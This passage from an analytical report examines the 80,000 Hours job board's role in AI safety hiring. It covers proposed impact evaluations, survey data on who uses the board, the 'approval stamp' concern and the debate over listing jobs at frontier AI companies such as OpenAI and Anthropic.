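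The evaluator proposed a method called regression discontinuity. Programmes score their applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally able, since selectors can't rank such similar candidates reliably. If many more of those just above it than of those just below work in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is probably the reason. Researchers could use this method with old scores and public career information, though most programmes are so small that several would need to pool their data.

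A MATS staff member replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, and that its largest funder had already investigated its impact in detail but hadn't published the results. He opposed admitting people at random, as some commenters had suggested, because weaker fellows could waste the time of scarce mentors in the few years that may remain before AGI. This is a serious objection to a randomised trial, but it applies much less to the evaluator's own proposal, which would use past decisions and wouldn't change who gets in.

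Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, argued that most of a course's value may come from its three best participants, and that comparing people near the cutoff reveals little about them. When a commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism made a similar point, the evaluator answered that outstanding people are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Similarly, a few exceptional hires could account for most of the job board's value, but they may be the people who would have found their jobs without it.

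The board has no cutoff for users, so 80,000 Hours would need another design. It could choose at random which of several equally rated vacancies to highlight, then ask the employers how many strong applicants they received, how long they took to fill the job and whom they hired. Users would still see every vacancy, so the trial would do them little harm. The trial would measure the value of prominence on the board, not the value of the board itself. With fewer than three known placements per hundred vacancies, staff would need thousands of vacancies to detect a change in hires, but they could detect a change in the number of strong applicants much sooner.

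## Whether the board narrows who enters AI safety and where they work

Some critics of the board care more about who it brings into AI safety and where those people work than about how many it brings in. They often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that the board draws on a narrow audience, that its users don't look beyond its listings, and that 80,000 Hours lists the wrong employers. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a board with a very mixed audience could still send most of its users to the same few companies.

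### Who uses the board

In the 2024 EA Survey, 17.6% of women said the job board had recently helped them have an impact, compared with 8.1% of men. So did 15.9% of respondents who did not identify as white, compared with 9.2% of white respondents. Rethink Priorities found similar gaps for several other resources that people can use without knowing anyone in effective altruism.

| Named as helpful, 2024 | Women | Men | Non-white | White |
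|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours job board | 17.6% | 8.1% | 15.9% | 9.2% |
| EA Opportunities Board | 5.7% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Online EA programmes | 7.8% | 3.6% | 9.8% | 3.2% |
| EA newsletter | 8.3% | 4.1% | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| GiveWell | 14.2% | 21.1% | 11.9% | 21.5% |

Personal contact with people in effective altruism showed the opposite pattern for ethnicity, with 45.4% of white respondents naming it, compared with 35.9% of other respondents. Highly engaged respondents also named it far more often than less engaged ones (60.9% compared with 17.9%). The board doesn't seem to favour insiders in this way. In 2022, less engaged respondents named the board more often than highly engaged ones did, and in 2024 Rethink Priorities did not include it among the factors on which the two groups differed.

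These results count against the claim that the board is more insular than personal networks. Without it, employers and job seekers would probably rely more on people they already know. One frustrated job seeker suggested that employers try their professional networks before opening a role to everyone. A hiring manager objected in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that networks partly reflect merit but also a preference for "people like us", whereas anyone can apply in an open round.

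However, the figures don't show that the board helps women or non-white applicants get hired. Women and non-white respondents may name the board more often because more of them are looking for a job, or because they have fewer contacts to name. The board's openness can't be the whole explanation, since anyone can use GiveWell's research too, and men and white respondents named GiveWell more often. The survey also covers all causes, so the gaps within AI safety could be smaller or larger.

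The survey also cannot show whether the board reaches people outside effective altruism, since they seldom take it. To find out, 80,000 Hours would have to ask new employees what they knew about the field before they saw the listing.

In November 2026, 80,000 Hours' page of featured employers had 54 entries. Only one, Concordia AI, had a location tag for Asia, and none had one for Africa or Latin America. Nineteen had a tag for remote work open to people anywhere. The board's staff admit that they are worse at finding jobs outside the United States and Britain, but even a complete list would lean towards those two countries because many of the best-known AI safety organisations are there.

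### Treating the list as the limit

Bækkelie (2024), a former curator of the board, has warned that people rely on it too much. In *Navigating Job Opportunities Beyond the 80k Job Board*, a talk to a Nordic effective altruism conference, she described an "approval stamp" effect that may lead people to restrict their career options. She encouraged her audience to learn how the board selects jobs and to apply the same principles where they live, with help from others in their local group.

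The board could plausibly narrow where people work, because its main contribution is recommending jobs. Vetting jobs is hard work, so someone who trusts 80,000 Hours to do it has an obvious reason not to look beyond the board, even though 80,000 Hours tells users there is a good chance their best option isn't listed. Nobody seems to have measured how many people consider only the jobs on the board.

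There is a little evidence that users have misunderstood what a listing means. Before September 2023, a critic ran a Twitter poll asking whether people knew that the board included some jobs mainly for career capital, with no way to tell which, and whether this was important. Of the 140 voters, 55% said they hadn't known and thought it was important. The other answers got about 15% each, so the total share who hadn't known, including those who didn't think it was important, was probably nearer 70%. The voters were people who happened to see the poll in a Twitter community for effective altruism, and they may not have been typical users of the board.

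The board's staff replied that they couldn't label each job as one kind or the other, because every job offers some of both. They planned to mark the organisations they recommended most, explain more clearly why they listed jobs, and link to forum discussions of each employer. In September 2023, the critic wrote that changes to the board had mostly resolved the problem. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours slightly widened its criteria for some of the junior jobs it lists for career capital. In August 2026, the critic added that the board looked misleading again, without giving details.

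Barnes has told job seekers that almost all impactful roles are outside EA organisations and that the board won't catch every good one. The job seeker he was answering replied that, for people the movement has encouraged to plan their careers around impact, the board is still the obvious place to go. Both are probably right, since Barnes was describing where the good jobs are and the approval stamp effect is about where people look.

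Other organisations add to the effect when they send people to the board. By late 2024, the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals no longer maintained its own AI safety job board. On its *Working on AI Safety* page, it recommended the larger 80,000 Hours board instead, saying that it had a wider range of jobs. Readers may well have gained more choice, but they also came to depend on the judgement of one small team. The Centre for Effective Altruism's board is only a partial alternative, because many of its listings come from 80,000 Hours.

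### How far employers cause the narrowness

A job board can bring in unusual applicants, but employers decide whom to hire. For *Thank You For Your Time*, Julia Michaels surveyed 91 people looking for high-impact jobs in August and September 2023 and interviewed 19 of them. Several interviewees thought they had lost out because they lacked a degree from a prestigious university. Others believed connections mattered more than how well they did in work tests, or couldn't afford to travel to the conferences where people make those connections. The survey responses included 11 mentions of immigration problems or perceived discrimination against people from the respondent's part of the world.

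The same respondents mentioned the 80,000 Hours website and job board as helpful 23 times, slightly more often than professional networks (20) or LinkedIn (16). Michaels had recruited some of them through 80,000 Hours' LinkedIn group, so the small difference is weak evidence that 80,000 Hours was more helpful. But respondents generally valued the board and blamed employers, though one interviewee complained that the board's most interesting jobs were in Europe.

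The interviews are evidence of how the hiring process feels to people still looking for work, many of whom had faced rejection, but not of how employers choose. Michaels regretted not collecting demographic data, without which she couldn't compare the experiences of men and women or of people from different countries. The interviewees' interests ranged from AI safety to climate change and global health.

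Employers in AI safety often want people who already know the field, as Barnes has said of many jobs on the board. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) likewise says that safety jobs at frontier AI companies can require years of experience and a thorough understanding of the risks. Some of this is sensible, since a researcher who doesn't understand the problem may waste a year on the wrong project. But a capable engineer from another industry can find a job on the board that looks suitable and still have little chance of getting it.

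Young people may face a similar problem. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The data came from the organisations' own hiring systems, so the 80,000 Hours board can't have caused the imbalance.

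The sample of 69 roles is too small to say much about the whole field, and it leaves out every organisation without a machine-readable public feed. About four roles (6%) counted as open to early-career people. To count, a role needed a word such as "junior" or "fellow" in its title, or a description that asked for two years' experience or less. About half the roles met neither this test nor the one for senior titles. If a third of those were in fact open to beginners, the early-career share would be about 22%.

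The board's staff can partly make up for this by looking for entry-level opportunities elsewhere. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours featured 26 early-career fellowships in American policy, more openings than it showed for any single AI safety nonprofit. But the fellowships are competitive too, and they don't guarantee a job afterwards.

### The dispute over frontier AI companies

Critics who say the job board sends people to the wrong places are mostly concerned about frontier AI companies. In 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum called on 80,000 Hours to remove the company from its job board. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had at the time to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. According to the critic, the company never came close to providing this and then disbanded the team. It had also used non-disparagement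 agreements to keep departing staff from criticising it, and a former OpenAI director had accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of withholding information from the company's board.

The critic accepted that some people might do useful safety work at OpenAI. But they would need unusual judgement and a good understanding of the company, and the critic thought a public job board was a poor way to find them.

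Barnes replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing existential risks, but that the board doesn't endorse organisations. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, it would be better if nobody stole its models, which is a fairly strong argument for the security jobs.

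The safety jobs were harder to defend, because outsiders can't easily tell what a safety team will work on. One participant was only about 55% confident that a job OpenAI called safety work had much to do with existential risk, and perhaps 25% confident that it did more good than harm. Barnes said he judged jobs mainly by the team they were in, and would stop listing a team's jobs if its published research didn't match its description. Another participant cited recent OpenAI papers on interpretability and supervising advanced AI as evidence that some of its staff did real safety research, whether or not the company ever used it.

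Others objected more to the board listing the job than to the job itself. One argued that OpenAI is so well known that anyone who would do good safety work there has already heard of it, so a listing mainly reassures people who were hesitating. If so, the board adds almost nobody useful while lending OpenAI credibility. But a security engineer who knows OpenAI well may not know that one of its teams has an opening. 80,000 Hours changed its disclaimers in response to the discussion, though one participant complained that they couldn't find any on the page.

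The argument resumed in 2025, when 80,000 Hours launched its video programme about the dangers of AI. A commenter asked why it was still advertising dozens of jobs at the companies creating the danger, including lobbying and making AI more capable. Barnes replied that the board's policy was not to list capabilities jobs at frontier companies, and asked for examples. He added that the board would never list a job its staff thought harmful in the hope that a conscientious person would do less harm in it than someone else.

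The commenter saw no serious reason to think anyone could reliably control superhuman AI, and concluded that safety research at these companies only makes them look responsible. People who believe this will object to all such listings, however carefully staff choose them. Barnes and most of the other critics disagree more narrowly, about how much real safety work particular teams do.

Another critic described a problem that would exist even if every listed job were useful. The critic thought that many ethically motivated researchers who might once have accepted the low pay and insecurity of academic work had been given approval to join the companies instead, leaving fewer independent experts to criticise the companies and advise governments. This objection is serious because 80,000 Hours assesses jobs one at a time, while the harm comes from many people making the same choice. The critic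 suggested separating these jobs from the rest of the board or flagging them as high-risk.

### Whether safety-minded people should work there

In an article last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours says that deciding whether to work at a frontier AI company is complicated. Safety researchers there may have better models, more computing power and closer access to the people who set the company's policies. But most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous AI, and even alignment research can make products more useful and so attract investment. 80,000 Hours also warns that colleagues may gradually change an employee's views, and that high pay can make it hard to leave.

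The previous section's argument about replaceable applicants applies here too. If OpenAI could easily have hired someone just as good, the board did little harm by helping it find the person it hired. 80,000 Hours doesn't accept this as an excuse for taking a harmful job. It argues that a job offer is some evidence that the recipient would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest companies like OpenAI are short of talent. By the same reasoning, a good hire for a safety team matters more than the board's sceptics tend to assume.

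*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post, argues against joining a frontier company because no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. It adds that employees who discover something important might be legally unable to share it outside the company.

Opposition to working at these companies grew in 2026. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, called on safety-minded staff to quit, arguing that company safety work wasn't slowing a dangerous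 race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to release.

Bengio acknowledged that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in where they go next, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that it and similar groups lack people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Funding on this scale weakens one of the main arguments for joining a company, but it doesn't give outsiders access to the companies' unreleased models.

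Some jobs also have no real equivalent elsewhere. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. An outsider can publish ideas about how Claude should behave, but Anthropic's staff decide which to use.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes the wider complaint that effective altruism is now too closely tied to AI companies to stop them and too willing to let AI take over from people. 80,000 Hours can't easily dismiss this complaint while it advertises jobs at these companies, even though it has become much more critical of them.

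### The listings in late 2026

The board still lists jobs at all three companies at the centre of the dispute, but only in safety, policy and security. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours warned on the board's Anthropic page that frontier companies were "gambling with our future" by rushing to build AI that improves itself. It advised people to take a safety job there only if they had a confident case for its impact compared with their other options, and had discussed it with others. Its advice on the board's OpenAI page in March had been stricter, recommending almost no jobs there except safety and security work, which it said could be extremely important if OpenAI built AGI.

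These warnings give the critics of 2024 and 2025 some of what they wanted, but won't satisfy people who consider any listing an endorsement. The companies also remain prominent. In November, 80,000 Hours showed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those 95 openings were about a third of the 279 in the employer page's listed totals. The real share is somewhat lower because the 279 leave out several employers, including METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. The next largest single employer with a listed total was FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, with 17.

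The companies account for a third of the openings partly because they are large and hire a lot, so their share isn't evidence that 80,000 Hours prefers them. Their share of the people who find jobs through the board may be smaller, since small organisations may depend on it more for applicants. Anthropic would get plenty of applications without the board, while a nonprofit such as Redwood Research, which had five openings, probably gains more from each listing.
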